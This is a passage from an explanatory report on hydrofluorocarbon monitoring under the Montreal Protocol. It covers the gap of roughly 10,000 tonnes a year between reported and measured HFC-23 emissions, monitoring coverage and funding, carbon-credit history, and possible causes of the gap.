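| Australia, all HFCs together | Similar to reported emissions |
| Europe, all HFCs together | Similar to reported emissions |
| Parts of Europe, HFC-134a | 51% below reported emissions |
| Parts of Europe, HFC-125 and HFC-143a (2013) | Below or consistent with reported emissions |
| China and India, HFCs other than HFC-23 | Could explain about a third of the emissions missing from reports worldwide |

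The European figure for HFC-134a suggests that countries overreported their emissions. Governments usually calculate these emissions from the amount of gas in cars and other equipment and an assumed leak rate. A plausible explanation is that the equipment leaks less than they assume. The summary has no separate result for the United Kingdom, although the Met Office, the country's weather service, helps produce regular estimates for north-western Europe from measurements at several stations.

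Worldwide, reported emissions match measured emissions much less closely. In 2019, national reports to the climate convention accounted for only 37% of measured HFC emissions, excluding HFC-23, in CO2-equivalent. Most of this gap exists because developing countries were not required to report their HFC emissions each year.

*New research estimates the future emissions of potent greenhouse gases* (Zeng, 2022) gives a measured total of about 0.8 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for that year. Roughly 0.5 billion tonnes of this was missing from reports. Emissions from China and India could account for about 0.17 billion tonnes of the gap. The other 0.33 billion or so probably came from countries that no station monitors, that do not report in the same format, or both.

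Measured HFC emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20% lower than scientists had projected, mainly because companies used less HFC-143a in commercial and industrial refrigeration. The Kigali limits had barely begun, so they cannot have caused the difference directly, though companies may have been preparing for them.

The HFC-23 record provides a test of the method. Between 1995 and 2014, measured emissions differed from expected emissions by an average of only 0.7 kt a year. A large, constant error in the calibration or the gas's assumed lifetime should have shown up in those years too.

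### CFC-11 as a precedent

Air measurements had already exposed one serious breach of the Montreal Protocol. The treaty required countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in foam, by 2010. Scientists expected leaks from old foam and equipment to continue but gradually decline.

Researchers reported in 2018 that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling more slowly since 2012 (Weiss, Ravishankara and Newman, 2021, *Huge gaps in detection networks plague emissions monitoring*). By the balance used for HFC-23, a slower fall means higher emissions if the rate of destruction stays the same. Stations in South Korea and Japan had also recorded raised levels of CFC-11.

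In May 2019 an international team used weather models to trace part of the increase to eastern China. According to the trade publication Sensors and Systems, emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year since 2013, about half of the new emissions worldwide. An investigation by The New York Times identified foam insulation production as a key source. The air measurements had identified the region, but finding out what the gas was used for required work on the ground.

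Emissions of CFC-11 began to fall soon after the problem became public. A comment in *IN BRIEF* attributes the fall to the international response and to action by the country involved. The timing fits that explanation, although air measurements alone cannot show why a factory stopped.

The method took about five years to detect the increase, and the 2019 study could not locate the source of the other half of the new emissions.

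### Where there are no stations

A station can pick up emissions from roughly 500 to 1,000 km around it, depending on the winds. Much of the world is farther than that from any suitable site. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025) quotes a 2020 report by the Ozone Research Managers, a group of atmospheric scientists who advise governments. It found coverage largely absent in these places:

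- all of South America and most of Africa
- eastern Europe and western, southern and central Asia
- large parts of South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand
- parts of North America

For HFC-23, the available regional estimates added up to only 6.1 kt in 2023, or 43% of the global total. Montzka and colleagues found no estimates from air measurements after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, all of which report generating the gas. One of AGAGE's five main stations is in California, but it samples mostly clean air from the Pacific, which is useful for estimating the global total and much less useful for estimating emissions from factories farther east.

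### Who runs and pays for the networks

Universities and research agencies in several countries run AGAGE's stations. NASA and several environmental agencies fund the network, according to Meteorological Technology International. NOAA runs the other main global network. Its staff and partners mostly fill flasks with air and ship them to a laboratory for analysis. NOAA's climate research programme partly funds the network's HFC measurements.

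Both networks therefore depend on American public money. In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed a 2026 budget with no funding for NOAA's climate research or climate laboratories, the science magazine Eos reported. The Daily Climate's *Mauna Loa Observatory faces closure under Trump budget proposal* reported that the budget would also have closed that observatory, in Hawaii, and three other atmospheric monitoring stations. NASA requested $3.9 billion for all its science programmes in 2026, 47% less than the $7.3 billion Congress had provided for 2025.

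According to SpaceDaily, members of Congress had drafted spending bills by January 2026 that rejected the cuts to both agencies, but the bills were not yet final. The administration's proposed 2027 budget would again cut more than $1 billion from NOAA, Dandan (2026) reported in *Proposed NOAA cuts could hit Pacific weather forecasts, fisheries and coral programs*. These totals do not show how much funding the HFC measurements would lose.

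Even a short interruption in measurements could do lasting damage, because global emissions are calculated from small differences between years. The amount of HFC-23 in the air rose by less than 3% in 2023. If a new network started with a calibration scale that differed by 3%, the change could hide a whole year's emissions.

### Plans for new stations

Governments began asking for better monitoring coverage after the CFC-11 case. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that from 2021 they requested studies of the gaps, then of possible sites and costs. The treaty's advisers have since proposed ten locations and given priority to southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central and southern South America.

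The advisers recommend starting cheaply, with local staff filling flasks with air twice a week for about six months to see whether a site works, then every other day for up to two years. Only then would the site get daily sampling or its own instrument. To see how much accuracy less frequent sampling would lose, researchers discarded most of the frequent measurements from existing stations. Sampling daily or every other day gave estimates close to those from the full data.

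The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, a presentation from November 2025, estimates the cost over five years:

| Option | Low estimate (US$ million) | High estimate (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One station with daily flask samples | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| One station with its own instrument | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Five stations (two with instruments) | 5.2 | 12.5 |
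| Ten stations (four with instruments) | 10.4 | 25.1 |

Even the high estimate for ten stations, which covers five years, is less than 3% of the Multilateral Fund's $965 million budget for 2024–2026.

New monitoring stations face practical problems as well as financial ones. At a pilot station on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, customs and transport problems delayed samples, and local hydrocarbon pollution interfered with some measurements. In some wind directions, the station picked up little regional pollution. The advisers concluded that a new site needs two years of measurements before anyone can be confident in its results.

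By July 2026, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in discussing or hosting stations, according to a 2026 Ozone Secretariat presentation. India and Saudi Arabia had taken part in informal talks but had not expressed such interest. In June the Multilateral Fund's executive committee had agreed to support pilot projects, and a European Union grant of €4.5 million was still pending.

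## HFC-23: the difference between reported and measured emissions

Countries reported releasing 1,003 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024. Air measurements indicate that actual emissions were about 14,000 tonnes. Other known sources account for at most about 2,500 tonnes of the difference, which leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained.

### How HFC-23 forms

Chemical plants make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride (HF). A chloroform molecule has three chlorine atoms, and the reaction replaces them with fluorine one at a time:

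- chloroform (CHCl₃) + HF → HCFC-21 (CHCl₂F) + HCl
- HCFC-21 (CHCl₂F) + HF → HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) + HCl
- HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) + HF → HFC-23 (CHF₃) + HCl

Operators try to draw off the HCFC-22 as soon as it forms in the second step, but some of it always reacts again first and becomes HFC-23. Chemists call this third step over-fluorination. Plants typically produce 1–3% as much HFC-23 as HCFC-22 by weight, and the rate can reach 4%, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

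Good design and careful operation can lower the rate but not bring it to zero. The chemical company DuPont kept one American plant at about 1.4%, while the world average in 2023 was about 2.1%. Making HFC-23 wastes raw materials, so companies have some reason to limit it. But a plant may earn more by making HCFC-22 faster, even if that creates more HFC-23.

HCFC-22 production generates about 95% of by-product HFC-23. Only about 50 factories worldwide must report their HFC-23 emissions, and 23 of them are in China.

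### Capturing and burning the gas

Plants separate HFC-23 from HCFC-22 by distillation and pipe it to an incinerator. Indian producers burn it at 1,100°C for at least two seconds. A well-run incinerator destroys more than 99% of the gas.

HFC-23 can still escape when the incinerator is not running. At a plant in Dordrecht in the Netherlands, it escaped during start-ups and shutdowns until the company installed new equipment at the end of 2023. Some Indian plants liquefy the gas and store it in a tank if the incinerator stops.

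Companies can also sell HFC-23 or turn it into other chemicals. In 2024 they reported making 710 tonnes for use as raw material, mainly for a gas used to make the insecticide fipronil. Reported consumption for other uses, such as chip-making, was about 2,200 tonnes. These markets are far too small for the roughly 24,000 tonnes that factories generate each year.

TEAP estimates that an incinerator costs $1.25–3.5 million to build and $300,000–600,000 a year to run. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports higher Chinese government figures from 2017, of $4–7 million to install an incinerator and $5–9 to burn each kilogram of gas. Even at that running cost, a company with an incinerator can prevent the equivalent of a tonne of CO2 for 30 to 60 cents. But it recovers none of the cost unless a government or a fund pays it.

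### What "to the extent practicable" requires

The duty to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" dates from 2020. Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that neither the Protocol nor any later decision defines the phrase. She said the Secretariat would consider the duty met if a country reported destroying some HFC-23 at each plant. On that reading, a plant could burn a small share of its HFC-23 and release the rest.

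Avipsa Mahapatra, a campaigner at EIA's American branch, argued that "practicable" means technically feasible, whatever the cost. Since incinerators can destroy over 99% of the gas, her reading would require plants to destroy nearly all of it.

In projects that the Multilateral Fund pays for, a plant meets the duty if it emits no more HFC-23 than 0.1% of the weight of the HCFC or HFC it is meant to produce. A plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 may therefore emit 50 tonnes of HFC-23. If its by-product rate is 2%, it generates 1,000 tonnes and must keep 95% of that out of the air, rising to 97.5% if the rate is 4%.

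The Fund wrote this limit into agreements with Mexico and Argentina in 2021, along with grants of $3.8 million and $2.3 million. Mexico's reported emissions then fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33 tonnes to zero. Independent inspectors must verify results at these plants before the Fund pays further instalments. The treaty itself does not set the 0.1% limit, which binds countries only through agreements like these or through their own laws, as in the United States.

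### Carbon credits for burning HFC-23

Developing countries began destroying HFC-23 on a large scale well before the Kigali Amendment. From 2006, their factories could earn carbon credits for doing so under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let richer countries meet climate targets by paying for cuts elsewhere. Each credit represented one tonne of CO2-equivalent, so burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned more than 10,000 credits. Nineteen projects joined the scheme, eleven in China and five in India.

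The scheme worked at first. Stanley and colleagues found that measured emissions fell from 13.3 kt in 2006 to 9.6 kt in 2009, partly because developed countries were also cutting theirs. But the scheme was expensive. In 2007 the law professor Michael Wara calculated that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million.

The credits also rewarded companies for creating more HFC-23. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) describes two plants that generated more of it when they could claim credits than when they could not. In Russia, which took part in a similar scheme, one plant raised its by-product rate from about 1% to more than 4%. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and other buyers soon followed. By the end of 2014, reported destruction under the scheme had fallen to zero, and measured emissions had risen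 back to 14.5 kt.

Scientists calculate expected HFC-23 emissions by adding the emissions that developed countries report to an estimate for developing countries. For that estimate, they multiply HCFC-22 output by a typical by-product rate and subtract the HFC-23 that companies report destroying. From 1995 to 2014, the total stayed close to the emissions derived from atmospheric measurements.

Expected and measured emissions matched less closely towards the end of the period. When Stanley and colleagues assumed that plants stopped burning HFC-23 once the credits ended, expected emissions for 2014 were 6.3 kt higher than measured emissions. They concluded that some plants had probably kept their incinerators running. Since 2015, measured emissions have been higher than expected.

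### The fall that did not happen

China and India then acted to cut their HFC-23 emissions themselves. China told the Multilateral Fund that it had prevented 45% of its HFC-23 emissions from HCFC-22 plants in 2015, 93% in 2016, 98% in 2017 and 99.8% in 2018. India ordered its producers in October 2016 to burn all of their HFC-23.

Stanley and colleagues calculated that the two countries' measures together should have prevented 17.1 kt of HFC-23 emissions in 2017, leaving global emissions of 2.4 kt, 87% less than in 2014. The concentration of HFC-23 in the air should have stopped rising after about 2016, but it kept rising. Measured emissions were about 14.9 kt in 2017 and reached 15.9 ± 0.9 kt in 2018, the highest on record at the time.

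Emissions fell by only about 1.6 kt between 2014 and 2016, while China reported preventing 13 kt in 2016 alone. An earlier study had interpreted the fall as a sign that China's programme was working, but a 6% drop in HCFC-22 output over the same two years could account for much of the fall.

The table shows measured emissions since the credit scheme began. The figures come from successive analyses, so small differences between them may not reflect real changes in emissions.

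| Year | Measured emissions (kt) | Destruction of HFC-23 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13.3 | Credit scheme starts |
| 2009 | 9.6 | Credits pay for incineration |
| 2014 | 14.5 | Destruction for credits ends |
| 2016 | 12.7 | China reports preventing 93% of emissions |
| 2018–2019 (average) | 16.9 | China reports preventing 99.8% |
| 2022 | 14.4 | Kigali duty binds China and India |
| 2023 | 14.2 | Duty binds every country that reports making HCFC-22 |
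| 2024 | about 14 | Same |

### The accounts for 2024

TEAP considers the reports for 2023 and 2024 complete in the sense that all the producing countries were bound to report. Its latest accounts compare these quantities:

| | Tonnes of HFC-23 |
|---|---|
| Generated as a by-product in 2024, according to countries | 23,809 |
| Emitted in 2024, according to countries | 1,003 |
| Emitted by all known sources, including TEAP's own estimates | 1,500–3,500 |
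| Emitted in 2024, according to air measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

By their own figures, countries let only 4% of the by-product escape. China reported 938 tonnes of the 1,003.

The third row adds 500 to 2,500 tonnes from sources that the reports may leave out. Most of the uncertainty comes from two of them. Turning HCFC-22 into the ingredients of Teflon and similar plastics may release 100 to 1,000 tonnes. HFC-23 that leaves HCFC-22 plants in waste and in other products may add 10 to 1,000 tonnes. The other sources, including chip-making, fire extinguishers and very cold freezers, add about 400 to 500 tonnes.

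Subtracting the known sources from the measured total leaves 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes unexplained, or 9,500 to 13,500 once measurement error is included. TEAP describes the gap as "of the order of 10,000 tonnes". Other fluorinated gases also form HFC-23 when they break down in the air, but less than about 200 tonnes a year. TEAP found no known source or combination of sources that could explain the gap, and it questions whether countries' reports cover every source. The gap was still unresolved at the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

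Published estimates of the gap vary partly because scientists subtract different amounts from measured emissions. For 2023, Montzka and colleagues estimate a gap of 11.4–12.8 kt between measured emissions and those expected from countries' reports. When they also allow for other known sources and for HFC-23 formed in the air, the range becomes 9.6–13.3 kt.

### Five times or fourteen times?

News reports often describe actual emissions as five times what countries report, but the 2024 accounts imply fourteen times. Both figures are correct, because they use different reported totals:

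| Reported or estimated emissions | Tonnes | Measured emissions compared with them |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Montreal Protocol, 2024 | 1,003 | 14 times as high |
| Reports under the Protocol and the UN climate convention combined, 2021 | 2,800 | 5 times as high (measured in 2023) |
| All known sources, recent years | 1,500–3,500 | 4 to 9 times as high |

The "five times" figure comes from Adam and colleagues, who compared measured emissions in 2023 with reported emissions for 2021, the latest year for which they had a full set of reports. They combined reports under the Protocol with developed countries' reports to the climate convention, which also cover uses such as electronics and fire protection.

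Russia accounts for much of the difference between the two totals. For 2021 it reported 1,100 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions under the climate convention but none under the Protocol. TEAP says some countries report to the climate convention without subtracting the HFC-23 they destroy or capture. That might explain the difference between Russia's two figures, though TEAP does not say whether Russia is one of those countries.

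In 2021, measured emissions were 15.5 kt, while countries reported 1.287 kt under the Protocol, although some did not yet have to report. By this comparison, measured emissions were already twelve times reported emissions, so the change from five to fourteen does not mean that the problem has nearly tripled.

### What the gap means for the climate

With the treaty's GWP of 14,800 for HFC-23, a gap of 10,000 tonnes a year equals:

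10,000 × 14,800 = 148 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year.

This is about four-fifths of the United States' current annual limit on HFC consumption. It is about a hundred times the combined excess of the four countries that appeared to have exceeded their HFC limits in 2024. The treaty's compliance process has dealt with those countries one by one, but Seki said in 2025 that no HFC-23 case was under investigation.

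Stanley and colleagues estimated the extra emissions for 2015–2017 at 24.4 kt, or 309 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, roughly what Spain emitted in 2017. They used a GWP of 12,690. With the treaty's higher value, the same gas would count as 361 million tonnes.

HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere so long that each year's excess emissions add to those of earlier years. If factories released an extra 10,000 tonnes every year for a decade, about 98% of the total would still be in the air at the end. Finding and stopping the source would prevent further emissions but would not remove the gas already released.

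### Emissions per tonne of HCFC-22

HFC-23 emissions can rise because factories make more HCFC-22 or because they burn a smaller share of the by-product. To separate the two, scientists divide global HFC-23 emissions by global HCFC-22 output. If output doubles and factories keep burning the same share, emissions double but the ratio stays the same.

Montzka and colleagues give a ratio of 1.1% for 2023, though dividing their published totals (14.2 kt by 1,175 kt) gives 1.2%. The ratio would have been about 2% if plants had released all the HFC-23 they generated, and between 0.1% and 0.3% if countries' reports were right. Measured emissions therefore lie roughly midway between the two.

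As a rough check, applying the Multilateral Fund's benchmark of 0.1% to all the HCFC-22 made in 2023 gives 1,175 tonnes of HFC-23. Countries reported emitting 959 tonnes, which would put the world as a whole within the benchmark, but measured emissions were twelve times that amount allowed. Even without the 500 to 2,500 tonnes that TEAP attributes to other sources, they would be at least ten times the benchmark.

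The measured total does not show which kind of factory released the gas. If an unknown source unrelated to HCFC-22 is responsible for part of the gap, HCFC-22 plants are emitting less HFC-23 than the ratio suggests.

### What has improved

Measured HFC-23 emissions fell by 16% between the 2018–2019 peak and 2023, although HCFC-22 output rose by 15% from 2019 to 2023. If emissions had grown in step with output, they would have reached about 19 kt in 2023 instead of 14.2 kt. The ratio of emissions to output has fallen from roughly 1.7% in 2019. This could reflect better destruction of HFC-23, plants generating less of it, or a decline in emissions from an unknown source.

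Factories are also keeping a good deal of HFC-23 out of the air. Countries reported generating about 23,800 tonnes in 2024, but only about 14,000 tonnes reached the atmosphere from all sources. Even if all of it came from these factories, they must have kept back about 9,800 tonnes. Companies sold or used up to 2,900 tonnes as a product or raw material, so they must have destroyed or stored at least about 7,000 tonnes. This assumes that countries did not overstate how much they generated.

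The history of the gap supports the same conclusion. If developing countries had destroyed none of the HFC-23 they reported destroying, the gap would have been about as large as their reported destruction. Montzka and colleagues found that it was about 4 kt a year smaller from 2015 to 2019. The difference had grown to about 11 kt by 2023, when countries reported destroying or using 23 kt and the gap was about 12 kt.

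But measured emissions have stayed near 14,000 tonnes a year since 2022, the first full year in which the duty applied to both China and India. Factories, however, report having only about 1,000 tonnes a year left to eliminate.

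## Possible explanations for the HFC-23 gap

Scientists have traced less than half of the world's HFC-23 emissions to a particular region. The largest source they have found is eastern China, where the Gosan estimate by Adam and colleagues is 5.6 kt for 2023. That is 4.7 kt more than China reported for the whole country, and the difference equals about 40% of the global gap. Nobody has located most of the other 60% or established why emissions from eastern China are so much higher than China reports.

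### What the regional estimates show

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, collected the regional estimates for 2023:

| Region | Measured from the air (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | About 20, for 2022 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 0.04, for all of Japan |
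| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

Outside China, unreported emissions in these regions make up only 2–4% of the global gap. Under-reporting is an old problem in Europe too. According to ChemistryViews, researchers estimated that western Europe's emissions in 2008–2010 were 60–140% higher than official figures, and that Italy's were at least ten times the official figure.

The Gosan estimate is strong evidence that China emits much more HFC-23 than it reports under the Protocol, especially because the estimate covers only the east of the country. It does not prove that the reported figure is wrong, because China has to report only emissions from factories that make HCFCs or HFCs, while the station detects the gas from any source. But other sources emit at most about 2.5 kt a year worldwide, so even if all of them were in eastern China, more than 2 kt of the difference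 would remain unexplained.

The measurements also cannot identify a factory, or show whether its operator released the gas deliberately, had a breakdown or measured badly.

About 8.1 kt of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023 came from places with no regional estimate. These include western China and five countries that report generating the gas (India, Russia, the United States, Mexico and Argentina). Together, the five countries reported generating only about 1.7 kt in 2023, or 7% of the reported total. Even if they had released all of it and other known sources had added their maximum of 2.5 kt, about 4 kt would still be unexplained. That 4 kt must have come mainly from parts of China that Gosan barely covers, from by-product that no country reported, or from an unknown source.

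China reported generating 19.2 kt of HFC-23 in 2023, more than enough to account for the missing gas, but no measurement shows that the missing gas came from there. India's report of zero emissions is equally hard to test. According to Stanley and colleagues, aircraft measurements in the summer of 2016 suggested that Indian plants were releasing a substantial share of their HFC-23, but this was legal until India's order of October 2016.

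### Sources other than HCFC-22 plants

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated how much HFC-23 each known source may add to the 1,003 tonnes that countries reported for 2024:

| Source | Estimated emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Turning HCFC-22 into ingredients for fluoropolymers | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
| Chip-making and other electronics | About 100 |
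| Fire protection | About 100 |
| Very cold refrigeration | 80–100 |
| Making fluorochemicals with electricity | 10–100 |
| Other fluorochemical manufacturing | About 70 |
| Impurity in HCFC-22 leaking from old equipment | About 27 |
| Use of HFC-23 as raw material | About 26 |

TEAP concluded that these sources cannot close the gap. It also found no significant new source since 2015 and no change in existing industries large enough to cause the gap.

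Fluoropolymer production is the most plausible explanation on the list. To make Teflon, companies heat HCFC-22 until it breaks apart and forms the gases they need, which also produces a little HFC-23. TEAP estimates that this amounts to 0.04–0.15% of the HCFC-22 used, or 380–1,440 tonnes of HFC-23 a year before any abatement. The rate would have to be about 1%, roughly seven times the upper estimate, to explain a gap of 10,000 tonnes.

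That estimate is based on little data, and factories that only process HCFC-22 do not have to report their HFC-23 emissions. Researchers who measured the air in southern China thought this source could be growing in importance. Ben Adam, who led the Gosan study, told Inside Climate News that it was probably the most important of the remaining sources but "nowhere near as important" as HCFC-22 production.

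Waste acid is another uncertain source. Making a tonne of HCFC-22 also yields about three tonnes of hydrochloric acid solution, which can carry dissolved HFC-23 off site. The gas then escapes from storage tanks or when customers use the acid, for example to clean metal. If the acid contained 0.02% HFC-23, about 700 tonnes a year would escape worldwide.

TEAP expects about 300 tonnes a year to escape from chip-making, refrigeration and fire protection. Even if all 2,200 tonnes that countries reported consuming for such uses in 2024 escaped at once, the extra 1,900 tonnes would be less than a fifth of the gap.

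Two laboratory studies in 2025 measured a key step in the formation of HFC-23 in the atmosphere, in which sunlight splits a compound called trifluoroacetaldehyde. Only 0.17% of the molecules that split produced HFC-23. Montzka and colleagues therefore halved their upper limit for this source, from 0.43 to less than 0.22 kt a year. This source may grow as HFO refrigerants spread.

Measurement error is an even weaker explanation. The global estimate of 14,000 tonnes would have to be at least four times too high for known sources to account for all the emissions.

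### Undeclared HCFC-22 production

A factory that makes HCFC-22 illegally is unlikely to burn its HFC-23 or report it. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Inside Climate News that tighter limits on HCFC-22 as a refrigerant could encourage illegal production. A few cases have come to light in China in recent years, and the illegal production of CFC-11 there is a precedent.

Undeclared HCFC-22 production would have to be very large to explain the gap. At the world average by-product rate of 2.1%, factories would have to make about 476,000 tonnes of undeclared HCFC-22 a year, or about 40% of reported world production, to generate 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23. Even at the very high rate of 4%, they would need to make 250,000 tonnes.

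Hiding that much refrigerant would be hard, because HCFC-22 leaks and scientists measure its emissions too. Those emissions total about 300,000 tonnes a year, and TEAP can attribute them to old equipment and raw-material use. Undeclared HCFC-22 would be harder to detect if factories turned it into plastics. Illegal production could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Destruction smaller than reported

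Countries reported that plants prevented 96% of their by-product HFC-23 from reaching the atmosphere in 2024. If those plants caused the entire 10,000-tonne gap, the actual share was about 54%.

Timing is the best evidence for this explanation. After 2014, a few developing countries reported preventing over 15 kt more HFC-23 emissions a year than before. Over the next four to five years, the gap grew from almost nothing to about 15 kt. Stanley and colleagues calculated that developing countries had prevented only 4.7 kt of emissions in 2017, against the 17.1 kt expected from China's and India's measures. They also calculated that if China had achieved its reported cuts, emissions from developed countries would have had to rise by 780% in two years, or India's by 690%, unless there was a lot of undeclared HCFC-22 production.

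The estimates for eastern China show the same pattern. Emissions there averaged 5.1 kt a year in 2021–2023, close to the 5.8 kt emitted in 2015, although China's reported abatement had become almost total in the meantime. The fall in the region's emissions between 2019 and 2023 accounted for about 80% of the worldwide decline.

The most likely main cause is therefore that less HFC-23 was destroyed than reported. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because an unknown source that began to grow in 2015 would have the same effect on the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere. Several causes may also be contributing, as Perry has suggested.

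### How an honest report can be wrong

A company can under-report without lying. TEAP gives the example of an operator who measures the main vent four times a year. If the HFC-23 happens to be going to the incinerator each time, the operator finds none in the vent and reports zero.

If a plant generates 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and its incinerator is out of action for a tenth of the time, the plant releases 100 tonnes. If the operator takes four samples at random times, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that the incinerator is running for all four, in which case the plant would report no emissions.

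An operator may also enter zero when the HFC-23 concentration is too low for the instrument to detect, or check only the vents named in the plant's permit. The report would then omit the HFC-23 that leaves in waste acid and waste water.

The formula a company uses can also hide emissions. Indian producers told the Ozone Secretariat that they calculate their HFC-23 figure as the amount sent for incineration, plus the closing stock, minus the opening stock. This counts only gas that reached the incinerator or the storage tank, so it leaves out any that leaked before the meter. The producers say their pipes and tanks form a closed system and they check for leaks, but a plant that relied on the formula alone could not detect a leak.

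Chinese plants use subtraction:

- emissions = HFC-23 generated − HFC-23 destroyed, sold, converted or added to storage

Both amounts are large, so a modest error in either can exceed the result. If Chinese plants generated 10% more HFC-23 in 2023 than the 19.2 kt they reported, and the extra gas escaped, they would have left about 1.9 kt of emissions unreported, twice what China reported emitting. Actual generation would have to be about 24% higher than reported to explain the 4.7 kt difference.

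Such errors are plausible because operators have trouble measuring HFC-23 generation. They can take a daily sample from the reaction unit and multiply the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 by the plant's output. Some Chinese companies avoided sampling because the gas at the sampling point contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid. Experts instead estimated generation from the amount of chloroform the plant had used and adjusted the result based on their experience.

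### Comparing reports plant by plant

| Country or region | Plants reporting | HFC-23 emissions reported for 2024 (tonnes) | Average per plant (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 938 | 41 |
| United States | 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
| North Korea | 1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| European Union | 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| India | 5 (in 2023) | 0 | 0 |

TEAP could not fully explain these variations. Plants differ in size, design, breakdowns and measurement methods, and some plants in the table make chemicals other than HCFC-22. Size seems to explain much of the contrast between China and the United States, because by their own figures for 2023, Chinese plants released 4.7% of the HFC-23 they generated and American plants about 5%.

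India's report of zero emissions is more surprising. Its producers say that their incinerators destroy 99.999% of the gas and that some plants can store it during a stoppage. Good equipment could bring emissions close to zero, but to emit nothing for three years, five plants would have had to avoid every leak and lose none of the gas in their acid. More likely, some emissions were too small to detect or fell outside what the plants measured. Their size is unknown.

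China reported HFC-23 emissions of 48 tonnes from 19 plants for 2020 and 1,090 tonnes from 20 plants for 2021, while measured emissions from eastern China fell from 6,000 to 4,600 tonnes. The reported increase therefore probably reflects better reporting. Government experts began inspecting every HCFC-22 producer yearly in 2021, and they may have found emissions that companies had missed.

### When buyers paid for destruction

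Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN carbon-credit scheme, outside auditors had to verify how much HFC-23 a factory had destroyed before it earned credits. Reported destruction approached 10 kt a year in 2010 and 2011, about three-quarters of it in China. Measured global emissions were close to the level expected from these reports. Factories could therefore destroy HFC-23 on a large scale, and their reported figures were broadly reliable.

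Some companies raised their by-product rates to earn more credits and also adjusted their output. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) describes a plant that stopped making HCFC-22 when it could earn no more credits and restarted when it became eligible again. Many other plants produced exactly the amount that qualified for credits. The scheme's managers cut the creditable by-product rate from 3% to 1% in November 2011.

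Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's biggest HCFC-22 producer, earned about $187 million from credits in the 2012 financial year, compared with $15.5 million from selling refrigerants. It used its profits to build a chemical complex that included a new 40,000-tonne HCFC plant, so payments for destroying HFC-23 helped finance a plant that would produce more of it. China's government taxed credit revenue at 65% and had collected nearly $2 billion by the end of 2012, mostly from HFC-23 projects.

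When the market collapsed, many companies threatened to release HFC-23 instead of destroying it. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund agreed to give China $385 million for the first stage of ending HCFC production for uses other than as a raw material. As part of the deal, China promised its "best efforts" to limit by-products. Companies then built 13 new destruction facilities, but the gap still opened in 2015.

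A shortage of incinerators is therefore a poor explanation, at least in China. A company can own an incinerator but not always run it, because running it costs money. After 2014, companies no longer earned credits for each tonne they burned, and the scheme's auditors no longer checked the amounts. However, Chinese companies received some government subsidies, and China's agreement with the Fund involved verification reports. The timing of the gap is consistent with less destruction, less accurate reporting, or both.

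### A test at a Dutch factory

Rust, Vollmer and colleagues tested how well abatement works at a Dutch fluoropolymer factory in *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (2024). The factory, Chemours' Dordrecht Works, makes HCFC-22 and turns it into Teflon and other plastics on site, as *HFPO-DA and Other PFAS in Air Downwind of a Fluoropolymer Production Plant* describes.

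The researchers released a known amount of a harmless tracer gas right beside the factory. About 25 km away, they measured both the tracer and HFC-23 from a tall mast. The tracer does not otherwise occur in the atmosphere, so all of it had to come from the experiment. Since the two gases had travelled together, the researchers could use one to calculate the other:

- HFC-23 released = tracer released × (extra HFC-23 at the mast ÷ tracer at the mast)

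For example, if the researchers had released 1 kg of tracer an hour and found twice as much extra HFC-23 as tracer by weight, the factory would have been emitting 2 kg of HFC-23 an hour. This method avoids much of the uncertainty in wind models, because the same winds dilute both gases.

The factory emitted more than it had reported, but its abatement was largely effective, according to the University of Bristol's *Pioneering study shows effective regulation and monitoring is key to tackling emissions*. *The struggle to curb HFC-23 emissions*, an article about the research by the industrial software company AVEVA, gives the emission rate as 0.19% of the weight of HCFC-22 produced, nearly twice the Multilateral Fund's benchmark of 0.1%. But if every HCFC-22 plant had matched this factory's rate in 2023, world emissions from these plants would have been about 2.2 kt. Rust and colleagues compared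 the possible reduction to 17% of aviation's CO2 emissions in 2019.

The result also bears on the fluoropolymer explanation, because the mast detected HFC-23 from the whole site, including the units that process HCFC-22, and the total was still low. A factory without abatement on those units could emit more. The experiment was also short and covered only one plant, whose operator says that emissions vary considerably over time, so it could have missed a period of high emissions.

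### The account from China

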